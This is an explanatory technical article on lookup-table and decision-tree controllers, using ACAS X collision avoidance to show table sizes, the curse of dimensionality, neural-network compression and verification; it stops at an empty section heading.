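# Input dimensionality as the limit of lookup-table and decision-tree controllers

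## How lookup-table and decision-tree controllers work

A controller is a device or program that repeatedly takes in numbers about a situation and picks an action. Examples include a thermostat and the unit in an airliner that instructs the pilots to climb when another aircraft comes too close. Many controllers calculate each action from a formula as they run, but lookup-table and decision-tree controllers store decisions that engineers worked out beforehand. A *lookup table* stores action values for every point on a grid of possible situations, and a *decision tree* is a sequence of yes-or-no tests on single numbers that ends in an action. Both suit safety-critical work because people can examine the decisions before the controller is used. Both also need a situation that a handful of numbers can describe, such as the five to seven needed to avoid a collision between two aircraft, rather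 than the millions in a camera frame.

### State, observation and input dimension

The *state* is the short list of numbers, such as distance, speed and heading, that describes the situation a controller must act on. An *observation* is a raw sensor reading, such as a camera frame, a radio signal, a text, or a scan from a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The *input dimension* is how many numbers a controller receives at each step.

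State and observation are easy to confuse because they are nearly the same in simple machines. When a thermometer reads 19 degrees, the reading is the observation and the room's actual temperature is the state, and the two differ only by the thermometer's error. A photograph of the same room is also an observation, but none of its millions of numbers is the temperature.

In aircraft collision avoidance, as with a thermometer, the observation is close to the state. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) describes how TCAS, which large airliners carry, locates other aircraft. Once a second, TCAS broadcasts a radio interrogation, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply automatically. It calculates distance from the signal's round-trip time, estimates bearing with a directional antenna, and reads the other aircraft's altitude from the reply. Filters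 then smooth these figures and derive their rates of change. The radio signals are the observation, and the distance, bearing, altitude and their rates make up the state. Getting from one to the other takes some arithmetic and a filter, so the designers of the decision logic could start from the state and treat its errors as moderate.

### The table in ACAS X

The best-documented safety-critical lookup-table controller is ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has funded since 2009 as a successor to TCAS. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, describes ACAS Xa as the general version for large aircraft and Xo as an addition for special operations, such as approaches to closely spaced parallel runways. It also lists Xu for unmanned aircraft, sXu for small unmanned aircraft, Xr for helicopters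 and a possible Xp for light aircraft.

These systems all issue *advisories*, the manoeuvres that the system tells the pilot or aircraft to make. For each combination of state values on its grid, the table stores the expected cost of each advisory, including the option of no advisory, and the system picks the option with the lowest expected cost. In *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) give the state variables for the two kinds of logic, one for climbing and descending and one for turning. The "intruder" is the other aircraft.

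| Vertical logic (five variables) | Horizontal logic (seven variables) |
|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the two aircraft | Distance to the intruder |
| Own vertical rate | Bearing to the intruder |
| Intruder's vertical rate | Relative heading of the intruder |
| Time until loss of horizontal separation | Own speed |
| Previous advisory | Intruder's speed |
| | Time until loss of vertical separation |
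| | Previous advisory |

A system that can only advise a climb or descent has no influence over the horizontal geometry, so the designers reduced that geometry to one countdown, usually written τ (tau). It is the number of seconds left before the two aircraft are so close horizontally that only a difference in altitude can keep them apart. Without τ, the vertical table would also need distance, bearing, heading and speeds as inputs. The horizontal logic similarly uses a countdown to the loss of vertical separation. The previous advisory is an input so that the system does not switch from climb to descend without good reason.

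### Filling the table backwards from the collision

The costs come from optimising over a *Markov decision process*, a mathematical description of a problem in which someone makes repeated decisions and chance affects the outcomes. It has four parts: the set of states, the set of actions, a transition model that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function that scores the outcomes. In ACAS X, the actions are the advisories. The transition model assumes that the intruder accelerates at random and that pilots respond after a varying delay. The reward function gives a large penalty for a collision and smaller ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. Without the smaller penalties, the best policy would be to alert at the slightest doubt, and pilots would soon ignore the advisories.

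The value of an action in a given state then obeys the Bellman equation, which Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, write as an update rule:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here Q(s,a) is the table entry for action a in state s, R is the immediate reward, T is the probability of landing in state s′, and γ is a discount factor that keeps the sum finite. Each entry equals the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the possible next states, assuming the best action is taken in each. Costs are negative rewards, so the action with the largest value is also the one with the lowest cost.

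*Dynamic programming* solves this equation efficiently. Since τ drops by one every second, the entries for any moment depend only on the entries for the moment after it, and the calculation can start at the collision and run backwards. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, explain the procedure on a small grid with relative altitude on one axis and time on the other. A few invented numbers show it at work. Let a collision cost 1 and any advisory 0.01. A climb lifts the aircraft one step of the grid with probability 0.5, and two steps or none with probability 0.25 each; a descent is the same thing downwards. With no advisory the aircraft keeps its altitude half the time and drifts one step up or down a quarter of the time each. The two aircraft collide if they are at the same altitude when the clock reaches zero. One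 second earlier, the costs are these:

| Own altitude relative to the intruder | No advisory | Climb | Descend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps above | 0 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| One step above | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| Level | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| One step below | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.01 |

This is already a lookup table. Extending it to two seconds before the collision requires only the lowest cost in each row. From level flight at two seconds, the cost of a climb is 0.01 for the advisory, plus 0.25 × 0.26 for the chance of staying level, plus 0.5 × 0.01 for the chance of rising one step, and nothing for the chance of rising two. The total is 0.08, compared with 0.26 for the same manoeuvre one second later. Repeating this step fills in the table up to the longest warning time of interest.

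The real calculation differs mainly in scale. Kochenderfer and his co-authors estimated in 2012 that collision avoidance might need as many as 10 million states, and reported that a desktop computer did the optimisation in about ten minutes. There are more possible trajectories through those states than particles in the universe. Dynamic programming accounts for them all without listing them, because all trajectories that pass through a state share that state's entry.

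### Reading the table in flight

Aircraft do not fly from grid point to grid point, so the system has to estimate costs in between. ACAS X uses *multilinear interpolation*, a weighted average of the surrounding entries in which nearer grid points count for more. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an aircraft is 130 feet above the intruder with 20.4 seconds to go, and the grid has points at 100 and 200 feet and at 20 and 21 seconds. The altitude lies 30% of the way from 100 to 200, the time 40% of the way from 20 to 21. The four surrounding points therefore get these weights:

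- 100 feet, 20 seconds: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42
- 100 feet, 21 seconds: 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28
- 200 feet, 20 seconds: 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18
- 200 feet, 21 seconds: 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12

If the stored costs of a climb at these points are 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, the interpolated cost is 0.15. The system does the same for every other advisory and compares the results. Each continuous variable doubles the number of surrounding points. The vertical logic has four continuous variables, so it uses 16 points; the previous advisory is a category and needs no interpolation. The horizontal logic has six continuous variables, so it uses 64 points. One such lookup a second still takes very little computing.

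In an example from the Flight Safety Foundation, not alerting has a cost of 0.8 and levelling off has a cost of 0.1, so ACAS X advises levelling off. When the state is uncertain, ACAS X averages the costs over several candidate states, weighted by their probability. During flight, it also adds costs for requirements that are awkward to build into the optimisation, such as a ban on descend advisories near the ground. Anyone who examines ACAS X therefore has to look at these added costs as well as the table.

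### A decision tree for the same task

A decision tree reaches its answer by a shorter route. The following one, with illustrative thresholds, handles the vertical problem in four tests:

1. Are there more than 30 seconds until the aircraft lose horizontal separation? If yes, no advisory. If no, go to test 2.
2. Is the own aircraft more than 600 feet above the intruder? If yes, no advisory. If no, go to test 3.
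3. Is it more than 600 feet below the intruder? If yes, no advisory. If no, go to test 4.
4. Is it above the intruder? If yes, climb. If no, descend.

The tree has five end points, or *leaves*, and each holds an action. A pilot or regulator can check the whole tree in a minute and trace any advisory back to the tests that led to it.

The tree is also wrong in places. Suppose an aircraft is 200 feet below a level intruder and climbing at 1,500 feet per minute. With 20 seconds left, the tree outputs "descend", which is also the best action in the simplified model that Kochenderfer and colleagues plot. Closer to the collision, their plot has a region where the best action is to climb, even though the aircraft is still below the intruder, because it no longer has time to stop climbing and pass underneath. The tree still outputs "descend" there. It tests only two of the five state variables, and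 vertical rate is not one of them. More tests would fix this case but make the tree longer. In practice, engineers usually use an algorithm that chooses the tests by fitting the tree to data or to an existing controller.

### Why engineers choose them

TCAS is an example of the alternative. Its logic projects both aircraft forward in a straight line. If the time to closest approach and the expected miss distance are both small, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent, assuming in each case that the pilot reacts after five seconds. It chooses the direction that gives more separation, then the mildest manoeuvre that still achieves a required minimum, 400 feet in Kuchar and Drumm's example. This part is hardly more complicated than the tree above, but designers added many further rules for sensor noise, slow pilots, reversals and multiple intruders. These rules interact, which makes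 the logic difficult to understand. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes a specialist who says that only "a small set of people really understand the pseudocode".

Katz and colleagues cite estimates that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft has it, and about 62 when both have it and their pilots comply. But they say that any change to its rules has far-reaching effects that are hard to predict. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany. One crew had descended on the air traffic controller's instruction, despite a TCAS advisory to climb. The other crew was following a TCAS advisory to descend, and TCAS did not reverse that advisory. Engineers later wrote a new rule for that geometry.

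To correct a bad decision by a table controller, engineers change the model or the penalties, rerun the optimisation and load the new table, leaving the code on board unchanged. Approving an update still takes substantial work. The tuning of ACAS X alternated between simulation and adjustment for 15 months.

The other attraction is that engineers can inspect the table, and can find and dispute the reasons behind its advice. Because it has millions of entries, they plot slices of it and investigate whatever looks odd. One slice, from a simplified model, shows no advisory in the last five seconds before a collision, because the model assumes pilots take exactly five seconds to respond and a later alert could achieve nothing. Another slice has a notch where the best action is to wait, even though the intruder is at almost the same altitude. Waiting briefly shows whether the aircraft will end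 up above or below it, and avoids an advisory that would need reversing. The notch surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years.

Lookups are also quick to simulate in bulk. The ACAS X team replayed more than 100,000 recorded encounters and generated many more from statistical models of the airspace. In the 2012 results, ACAS X reduced collision risk by 47% and alerts by 40% compared with TCAS. It did worse in one category, issuing 38% more advisories on approaches to parallel runways, because the optimisation model did not include that procedure. The team found this gap by simulating against separate data.

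Regulators have accepted the approach. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets global aviation standards, recognised ACAS Xa in November 2022 as an alternative to the latest version of TCAS, through *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) lets large aeroplanes carry either system. However, in April 2025 EUROCONTROL could not say when the first equipped aircraft would fly in Europe, because some components still lacked approval. ACAS Xa does not yet have service experience on the scale of TCAS.

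This method depends on the tracker, which converts radio replies into the five or seven numbers that the table takes as input. Many machines that need a safe controller have no equivalent. A car approaching a pedestrian gets no radio reply giving the pedestrian's position, and a drone may meet a glider that carries no transponder. How can a table or a tree choose an action when its input is a picture, a lidar scan or a sentence?

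## Calculating a table's size and reducing it

Whether a table can take a given input is first of all a matter of arithmetic. A lookup table has one entry for every combination of grid values and every action, so its size is a product:

$$\text{entries} = n_1 \times n_2 \times \cdots \times n_d \times |A|$$

Here d is the number of state variables, n₁ to n_d are the numbers of grid values for each variable, and |A| is the number of actions. Multiplying the number of entries by the bytes per entry gives the memory. Entries are usually stored in single precision, which takes four bytes each.

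VerticalCAS, an open-source imitation of an early ACAS Xa that Julian and Kochenderfer built for research, makes a convenient first case. Its grid has 65 relative altitudes, 39 vertical rates for each aircraft, 41 values of the countdown τ and nine previous advisories, which multiply to 36.5 million states. With nine advisories to score in each state, the table has 328 million entries and takes 1.3 GB. (Julian and Kochenderfer give 1.22 GB, the same amount in units of 2³⁰ bytes.)

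### The size of the ACAS Xu table

The horizontal logic of ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, has seven state variables and a larger table. Julian, Lopez and colleagues, in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, count 120 million states and five advisories, which makes 600 million entries, or 2.4 GB at four bytes each. Dynamic programming had produced a table 180 times as large, roughly 430 GB, which the team reduced to this size by removing most of the grid points. Memory on aircraft is scarce. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, cite a current flight management computer with 512 MB.

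Published sizes vary because the table has gone through several versions. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 41 distances, 39 bearings, 39 relative headings, 12 speeds for each aircraft and 10 countdown values. Each of the five previous advisories therefore has 90 million states, which take 944 MB, and the whole table takes 4.7 GB.

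Adding one more variable with ten values, such as the intruder's turn rate, would increase the 2.4 GB table to 6 billion entries and 24 GB. The table that dynamic programming must first produce would grow to 4.3 TB, and a second ten-value variable would increase that table to 43 TB.

Covering a second intruder would add its distance, bearing, heading, speed and countdown to the table's inputs. On the grid of Boniol and colleagues, these five have 7.5 million combinations, so the table would grow from 4.7 GB to about 35 petabytes. ACAS X avoids this by looking up each intruder separately and combining the costs, which is one reason the table holds a cost for every advisory instead of just the best one.

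A single table for both horizontal and vertical manoeuvres would also be too large to be practical. Cone, Owen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System*, estimate that it would need terabytes. The grids above lead to a similar estimate. VerticalCAS has about 99,000 combinations of altitude and vertical rate, and ACAS Xu has 9 million combinations of distance, angle and speed, so a combined table would have 890 billion states. With nine combined advisories and two bytes per entry, it would take 16 TB. Including the previous advisory as an input would multiply that by nine.

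### The curse of dimensionality

Using fewer grid values would shrink all of these tables, but at the expense of accuracy. Suppose each variable runs from 0 to 1, the cost changes by at most L per unit along any variable, and the controller reads the nearest grid point. If the grid spacing is h, each variable is off by at most h/2, and the error in the cost is at most dLh/2. To keep the error below some ε, the spacing has to be 2ε/(dL) or less, which takes about dL/(2ε) values per variable. The number of grid points is then

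$$\left(\frac{dL}{2\varepsilon}\right)^d$$

Halving the permitted error doubles the number of values along every variable, which multiplies the table's size by 32 for five variables and 128 for seven. Richard Bellman, who developed dynamic programming in the 1950s, called this exponential growth with the number of variables the *curse of dimensionality*. With 101 values per variable, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives 10,201 grid points for two variables, more than 10⁸ for four and more than 10¹² for six. A robot arm has at least two state variables per joint, a position and a velocity, so an arm with six joints has at least twelve.

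Could a cleverer algorithm get round this? Chow and Tsitsiklis proved in 1989 that in the worst case none can. As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states their result, the number of arithmetic operations needed to get within ε of the true values grows at least at the rate

$$\left(\frac{1}{(1-\beta)\,\varepsilon}\right)^{2d_s+d_c}$$

where d_s is the number of continuous state variables, d_c the number of continuous action variables and β the discount factor. With six state variables and a fixed list of advisories, the exponent is 12, and halving ε multiplies the work by 4,096. The grid alone would account for a factor of only 64. The other 64 comes from the averaging in the Bellman equation, which at every grid point sums over the possible next states. For this reason *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the cost of one pass over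 a uniform grid at n²ᵈ|A| operations. ACAS X designs keep this second factor small by assuming only a few possible accelerations. In VerticalCAS, each state and advisory leads to just nine possible next states, and a computer solves the whole problem in a few minutes.

The proof covers the worst case among problems in which rewards and transition probabilities change smoothly, and problems with more structure can be easier. If the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, for example, a small matrix holds the entire value function. A planner can also search forward from the current state instead of using a table. The computation this takes does not depend on the number of states, but it grows exponentially with the number of steps the planner looks ahead, and the *Survey* reports a proof that this growth is also unavoidable in the worst case. Collision avoidance has plenty of structure,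 and the reductions described below all depend on some part of it.

### A cross-check from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Another branch of control theory has met the same limit independently. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* calculates from which states a machine can still avoid failure. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, define the value of a state x as

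$$V(x) = \sup_{u}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ l(x(t))$$

where l is the distance to the nearest failure, negative once failure has happened, and u is a sequence of control inputs. The minimum picks out the closest call along a trajectory, and the supremum picks the controls that make it as mild as possible. If V(x) is zero or more, some sequence of controls keeps the machine safe for good. Other versions add a disturbance, such as wind or an opponent, that does its worst. Numerical solvers store V on a grid and work backwards from failure, much as ACAS X works backwards from the collision. The result is again a lookup table, with one number per grid point.

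Engineers have been speeding up these solvers for two decades. One of the fastest is the graphics-processor program in Weekly and Bayen (2026), *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*. It solves a pursuit problem with four state variables and 31 values for each, about 920,000 grid points, in 16 milliseconds. Earlier work typically took minutes to hours per case. But the program handles only two to four variables. At the same time per grid point, which is optimistic, six variables would take about 15 seconds and eight about four hours. The eight-variable grid would also fill 3.4 TB, even at a coarse 31 values per variable.

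Wang and colleagues use one more variable, for a model car that has to stay on a race track. Its state is two position coordinates, heading, speed and turn rate, on a grid of 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17, or 159 million points. The ACAS Xu table is similar in size, with 120 million states. Because the two groups of engineers had different aims and software, this similarity suggests that the limit of five to seven variables is not specific to aviation. For larger problems, Wang and colleagues suggest breaking the system into smaller parts or learning an approximate value function.

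### Leaving variables out

The biggest saving in ACAS X came from the choice of state variables, before any computation. The vertical logic replaces the horizontal geometry with the countdown τ. On the ACAS Xu grid, that geometry takes 9 million combinations of distance, angles and speeds. VerticalCAS uses 41 values of τ instead, about 219,000 times fewer.

This works because a climb or descent hardly affects the horizontal geometry, but the vertical logic cannot distinguish between horizontal geometries with the same τ. The VerticalCAS model also assumes that τ drops by exactly one every second, which is wrong if the intruder turns.

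The countdowns make it possible to split the problem into a vertical and a horizontal table. This saves space because the sizes of separate tables add, while combining their variables in one table would multiply them. Tens of millions of states plus 120 million is manageable, unlike the 890 billion in a combined table. But neither table can be used to compare a climbing turn with a level one. Cone and colleagues accept that the separate tables are safe and suitable for operations, but expect that a single three-dimensional logic could make alerts simpler and flights safer.

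Applying the same reduction to another machine requires checking that the actions have little effect on the variables it removes. For a car that can brake and steer at once, the time until it reaches a pedestrian depends heavily on braking, so a steering table indexed by that time would rest on a false assumption whenever the car also brakes.

### Thinning, rounding and folding the table

After dynamic programming, the ACAS Xu team removed grid points in regions where the costs vary smoothly, since neighbouring entries there carry almost the same information. Removing them gave the 180-fold reduction, with only a minor effect on decision quality. It doesn't reduce the computation on the ground, because the full table has to be computed before points can be removed.

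Storing each number in half precision, two bytes instead of four, cuts the table's size by another factor of two. Half precision keeps about three significant digits, which is enough when the controller only has to rank a few costs. Earlier work on ACAS Xa found no appreciable loss, and also merged blocks of states with identical scores. Together, the two measures made the vertical table small enough, but not the much larger horizontal one.

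Julian, Lopez and colleagues then used the symmetry of the problem. An intruder on the left calls for the mirror image of the response to an intruder on the right, so much of the table repeats itself. Their method, which they call *origami compression*, has four steps:

1. Cut the table into 25 smaller ones, one for each pair of previous and current advisory.
2. From each, subtract its lowest score over all values of τ and keep those lowest scores separately.
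3. Compare every pair of the resulting tables, both directly and after reversing the signs of the bearing and the relative heading.
4. Wherever two tables differ by less than a chosen tolerance, store one and use it for both.

A higher tolerance leaves fewer tables. The researchers tested several settings on 1.5 million simulated encounters, together with a neural network described below:

| Version | Size | States where the best advisory changed | Probability of a near mid-air collision | Probability of an alert |
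|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | over 2 GB | – | 1.546 × 10⁻⁴ | 55.5% |
| 15 shared tables | 813 MB | 0.34% | 1.545 × 10⁻⁴ | 55.5% |
| 8 shared tables | 493 MB | 0.36% | 1.545 × 10⁻⁴ | 55.6% |
| 7 shared tables | 447 MB | 5.98% | 1.296 × 10⁻⁴ | 65.3% |
| 1 shared table | 173 MB | 11.61% | 1.554 × 10⁻⁴ | 62.6% |
| Neural network | 2.4 MB | 2.07% | 1.272 × 10⁻⁴ | 53.1% |

Eight shared tables seem like the sensible choice. Going from eight to seven saves only 46 MB and raises the share of states where the best advisory changes from 0.36% to nearly 6%. The seven-table version has fewer near-collisions, but only because it alerts more often, which designers could achieve more directly by adjusting the penalties. Origami compression also makes each lookup about 30% slower.

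### Replacing the table with a neural network

The last row of the table shows a different kind of compression. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters so that the formula reproduces given examples. Julian, Lopez and colleagues trained a network on the ACAS Xu table, with the seven state variables as inputs and the scores of the five advisories as outputs. The network has about 600,000 parameters, a thousandth of the table's 600 million entries.

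Ordinary training, which minimises the average squared error, gave accurate scores but often ranked the advisories wrongly, because in many states the best two have almost equal scores. The researchers therefore penalised an error more heavily if it made the best advisory look worse or another one look better. This raised the share of the table's turning advisories that the network kept from 72–74% to 90–94%.

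In simulation, the network had fewer near-collisions than the table and alerted less often. The paper attributes this to the network's smoothness. The simulated system read the table at the nearest grid point, which gives the alerting regions jagged edges, while the network accepts any value between grid points. It also notes that the encounters were mostly near misses, so the lower alert rate may not hold in ordinary traffic.

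Accuracy averaged over all states can also overstate how well a network performs when it has to act, because in most states the right output is no advisory. Boniol and colleagues compared five networks from a later, widely used set with the ACAS Xu tables. The networks agreed with the table in 92–99% of states where it gives no advisory, but in only 57–70% of states where it calls for a turn. Part of this gap may arise because those networks were trained on an early prototype of the table. Even so, anyone given a single accuracy figure for a compressed controller should ask for the figure on the states where it has to act.

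Boniol and colleagues convert the table into a *binary decision diagram*, a sequence of yes-or-no tests on the binary digits of the state, in which identical branches merge into one. The diagram gives exactly the table's advisory at every grid point and reduces each table from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB. Part of the reduction comes from storing only the best advisory for each state, where the original stores five costs. A plain list of the best advisories, at one byte each, would take 90 MB per table, which is still more than 30 times the size of the diagram. But without the costs, the diagram can handle only one intruder at a time.

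### Learning a value function without a table

The compression methods described so far all start from a finished table, so they reduce the data stored on the aircraft but not the computation needed on the ground. To handle more variables than a grid can hold, engineers have to estimate the value function directly from simulated experience.

Sunberg, Kochenderfer and Pavone (2016), in *Optimized and Trusted Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, use a fairly simple formula for the value of a state, a weighted sum of features defined on grids. The computer fits the weights to large numbers of simulated steps. The result only sets the separation distance in a simple rule-based logic and does not control the aircraft directly. An error can therefore only lead to a wrong distance, and regulators could approve the logic for the whole range of distances.

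Cone and colleagues rely more on the learned function. Their network takes 25 inputs and scores nine combinations of climbing, descending and turning, so it covers the joint problem that would need terabytes as a table. A grid with ten values for each of the 25 inputs would have 10²⁵ points, while the network has about 1.6 million parameters. An earlier version performed worse than the pair of tables, partly because its designers had not tuned the penalties, and the 2022 work was meant to fix this.

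Reachability researchers do something similar with DeepReach and related programs, which train a network to satisfy the equation that a grid solver solves point by point. Weekly and Bayen note that such a network is quick to evaluate but harder to certify. A grid solver gets provably closer to the right answer as the grid gets finer, but a trained network has no such guarantee and has to be checked afterwards.

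### Checking every possible input

For a network with few inputs, that check can be exhaustive. The method divides the input space into boxes, each with a range for every input, such as a distance between 5,000 and 5,500 feet and a bearing between 10 and 12 degrees. For each box, a verification program bounds the result of each layer of the network in turn to calculate which advisories the network could give anywhere in the box. The bounds hold for every point in the box, so once all the boxes have passed, every input has been checked.

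The number of boxes follows the same product formula as the table's size. With 50 ranges per input, there are 125,000 boxes for three inputs, 312 million for five and 780 billion for seven. This is one reason researchers often train many small networks instead of one. The previous advisory and the countdown select the network, so each network needs only three to five inputs. For the 25 inputs of Cone and colleagues, cutting each range in half would make 33 million boxes, and each box would still be far too large to separate one advisory from another.

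Dividing the input space into uniform boxes wastes computation because most of the space lies far from any boundary between advisories. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, start with one box covering the whole space and split it only where more than one advisory is possible. They first run the network at the corners of each box, and if the corners give different advisories, they split the box without calling the slow verification program.

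Another approach is to round the controller's inputs to a grid before passing them to the network. The network can then receive only a finite number of different inputs, so you can check it by running it on each one. It acts like a lookup table that computes its entries on demand. This works for networks of any size or design, but again only with few input variables.

This kind of check covers one decision at a time. *Reluplex* (2017), named after one of the first verification programs, checks the ACAS Xu networks against rules such as "if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, advise a turn". A controller can satisfy every such rule and still steer the aircraft into a collision over a minute or two, because each advisory changes the next situation.

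### Collisions in a compressed prototype

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the whole sequence of decisions made by the 45 small networks that had replaced the ACAS Xu table. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory immediately and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, so a failure could not be blamed on sensor error, imperfect responses to advisories or intruder maneuvers.

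They worked backwards from all possible near-collisions, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and at the same altitude, and divided these into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, then ran the networks on the rounded positions to see which would have produced the advisory in question. They repeated this until no earlier position remained or the path reached 60,760 feet, the distance at which the system switches on. If it reached that distance, they had found a complete path from a harmless start to a near-collision.

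The search found such paths within about a minute. Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one path, the own aircraft is slow and the intruder fast, and the networks advise a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, which is still too late. In another, the own aircraft is already moving clear of an intruder approaching from behind, and the networks turn it back into the intruder's path. A third path lasts 159 seconds and ends with a sudden switch from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. The switch happens when the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, where its bearing jumps from −180 to +180 degrees.

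Random simulation would rarely have found these cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million encounters, the number the developers had used. A batch contained 17 collisions on average with both aircraft at the same altitude, but most batches contained none when the aircraft started at different altitudes. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, found a similarly low rate of about 8 collisions per million when they varied all conditions at once. When they fixed some conditions at unfavourable values and let the intruder turn, the rate rose to 2% in the worst of their tests.

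Bak and Tran also used this method to prove safety. When the aircraft carrying the rounded system flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they showed in 32 minutes that it never collides under their assumptions. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they again found a collision. The proof therefore covers only fast aircraft, which limits its value for a system meant for drones.

These experiments ran the networks but not the table they had replaced, so they do not show how much of the fault comes from the compression. A table with the same range limit would probably also alert too late against a fast intruder. The jump in the bearing looks more like a weakness of the networks, and Christensen and colleagues suspect that the same jump causes the errors in their own networks. Boniol and colleagues tested the table against ten rules from the *Reluplex* work and found that four of them fail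 in at least one part of it. A safety case that relies on agreement with the table therefore also needs evidence that the table itself is safe in flight.

### Keeping part of the table as a fallback

If a network agrees with the table in 98% of states, the remaining 2% can stay in a table. Christensen and colleagues call this design a *Safety Net*. The onboard system first checks the table of exceptions, using the stored advisory if the current state is there and running the network otherwise.

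In 2021, an earlier team built the list for ACAS Xu by the box method, adding every box in which it could not prove that the network agreed with the table. Christensen and colleagues ran their networks at every grid point and stored all the mismatches. The networks matched the table at 99.65% of points for HorizontalCAS, an open-source horizontal counterpart of VerticalCAS, and at 97.77% for VerticalCAS. Networks and exceptions together took 4.76 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 222.83 MiB for VerticalCAS (one MiB is about 1.05 MB).

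The guarantee holds at every grid point but not between them. Between grid points, the system uses the nearest one, whereas ACAS X would interpolate. The 2021 design's guarantee is stronger because it covers whole boxes.

The memory saving is less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with the 4 GiB that a full ACAS X needs, but the two open-source problems are far smaller. HorizontalCAS, for example, assumes a single fixed speed for each aircraft. Because this version stores only the best advisory, the fair comparison is a plain list with one byte per state. That list would take 2.1 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 34.8 MiB for VerticalCAS, less than the Safety Nets in both cases. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact encoding of the exceptions would shrink the VerticalCAS system to about 20 MiB. They also calculate that the full range of ACAS Xu would need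 around 1.2 billion states for each network, against 54,000 in HorizontalCAS, and warn against treating their sizes as estimates for a real system. Whether a network with exceptions would take less memory than a compressed table at full scale is still an open question.

### Whether the network is fast enough

ACAS X updates its advisory once a second, and sources disagree on whether a neural network can run that fast. Cone and colleagues say that tables remain the solution because the compressed network failed to run at the required rate. Julian and Kochenderfer say that the network does not increase computation time, and *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) reports that the networks run faster than the tables.

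Much of the disagreement arises because there were two designs. The original single network, with 600,000 parameters, took 0.32 milliseconds per state on a workstation, about 100 times as long as a table lookup. A library for fast matrix arithmetic cut this to 0.077 milliseconds. According to *Reluplex*, the developers then replaced the single network with the 45 small networks to save time. Each has about 13,000 parameters, and the system runs only one per state, so it does around 45 times less arithmetic. Cone and colleagues refer to the first design, while the more favourable statements mostly refer to the second.

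Hardware also affects speed. Boniol and colleagues timed the small networks against the tables on a desktop computer and got the opposite of the 2016 result. A network took 1.6 microseconds on average, and a lookup took 123. A likely reason is that lookups at random places in a table of nearly a gigabyte often have to wait for main memory. On four small embedded boards, which could not hold the tables, the networks took between 72 and 514 microseconds on average, and the slowest single run took 16 milliseconds.

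Even at 0.32 milliseconds each, about 3,000 evaluations fit into a second. A real system needs many evaluations per second because it scores several candidate states for each of several intruders, and certified avionics processors are slower than workstations. Cone and colleagues give no timing for their statement, so it is unclear how far the first network fell short. For the small networks, the published figures leave a comfortable margin. Anyone assessing such a design should ask for the longest run time on the actual flight computer with the maximum number of intruders.

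### How many variables these methods gain

The size formula implies that shrinking a table by a factor F makes room for log F / log n more variables, if each variable has n grid values. The neural network's factor of 1,000 makes room for three more variables with ten values each, or not quite two with 40 values, which is typical of the angles in ACAS Xu. Combined with the 180-fold thinning, the reduction is 180,000-fold, enough for about five ten-value variables. Replacing the horizontal geometry with a countdown makes room for about five more.

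ACAS X could not have flown without those gains, and they may well determine whether a table is feasible for another machine whose state has six or eight variables. In practice, these methods add only a few variables, so they would not help a controller whose input is thousands of numbers. Learned value functions do reach 25 inputs or more, but they leave no table to inspect and no way to check every box.

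## Fitting a decision tree to the controller

A decision tree can take more variables than a lookup table and still be small enough to check. The tree divides the state space only where the action changes, while a table may repeat the same action in thousands of neighbouring entries. The tree also never tests a variable that doesn't affect the action.

*dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020) converts a heating controller's lookup table into a decision tree with four leaves. The building has ten rooms, two of them with heaters, and the table lists safe settings for 26,244 combinations of the ten temperatures. The tree turns on one heater when room 2 is at 20.625 degrees or below, and the other when room 5 is at or below that same temperature. It does not use the other eight temperatures, so the building needs two sensors instead of ten.

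### Building the tree from a table

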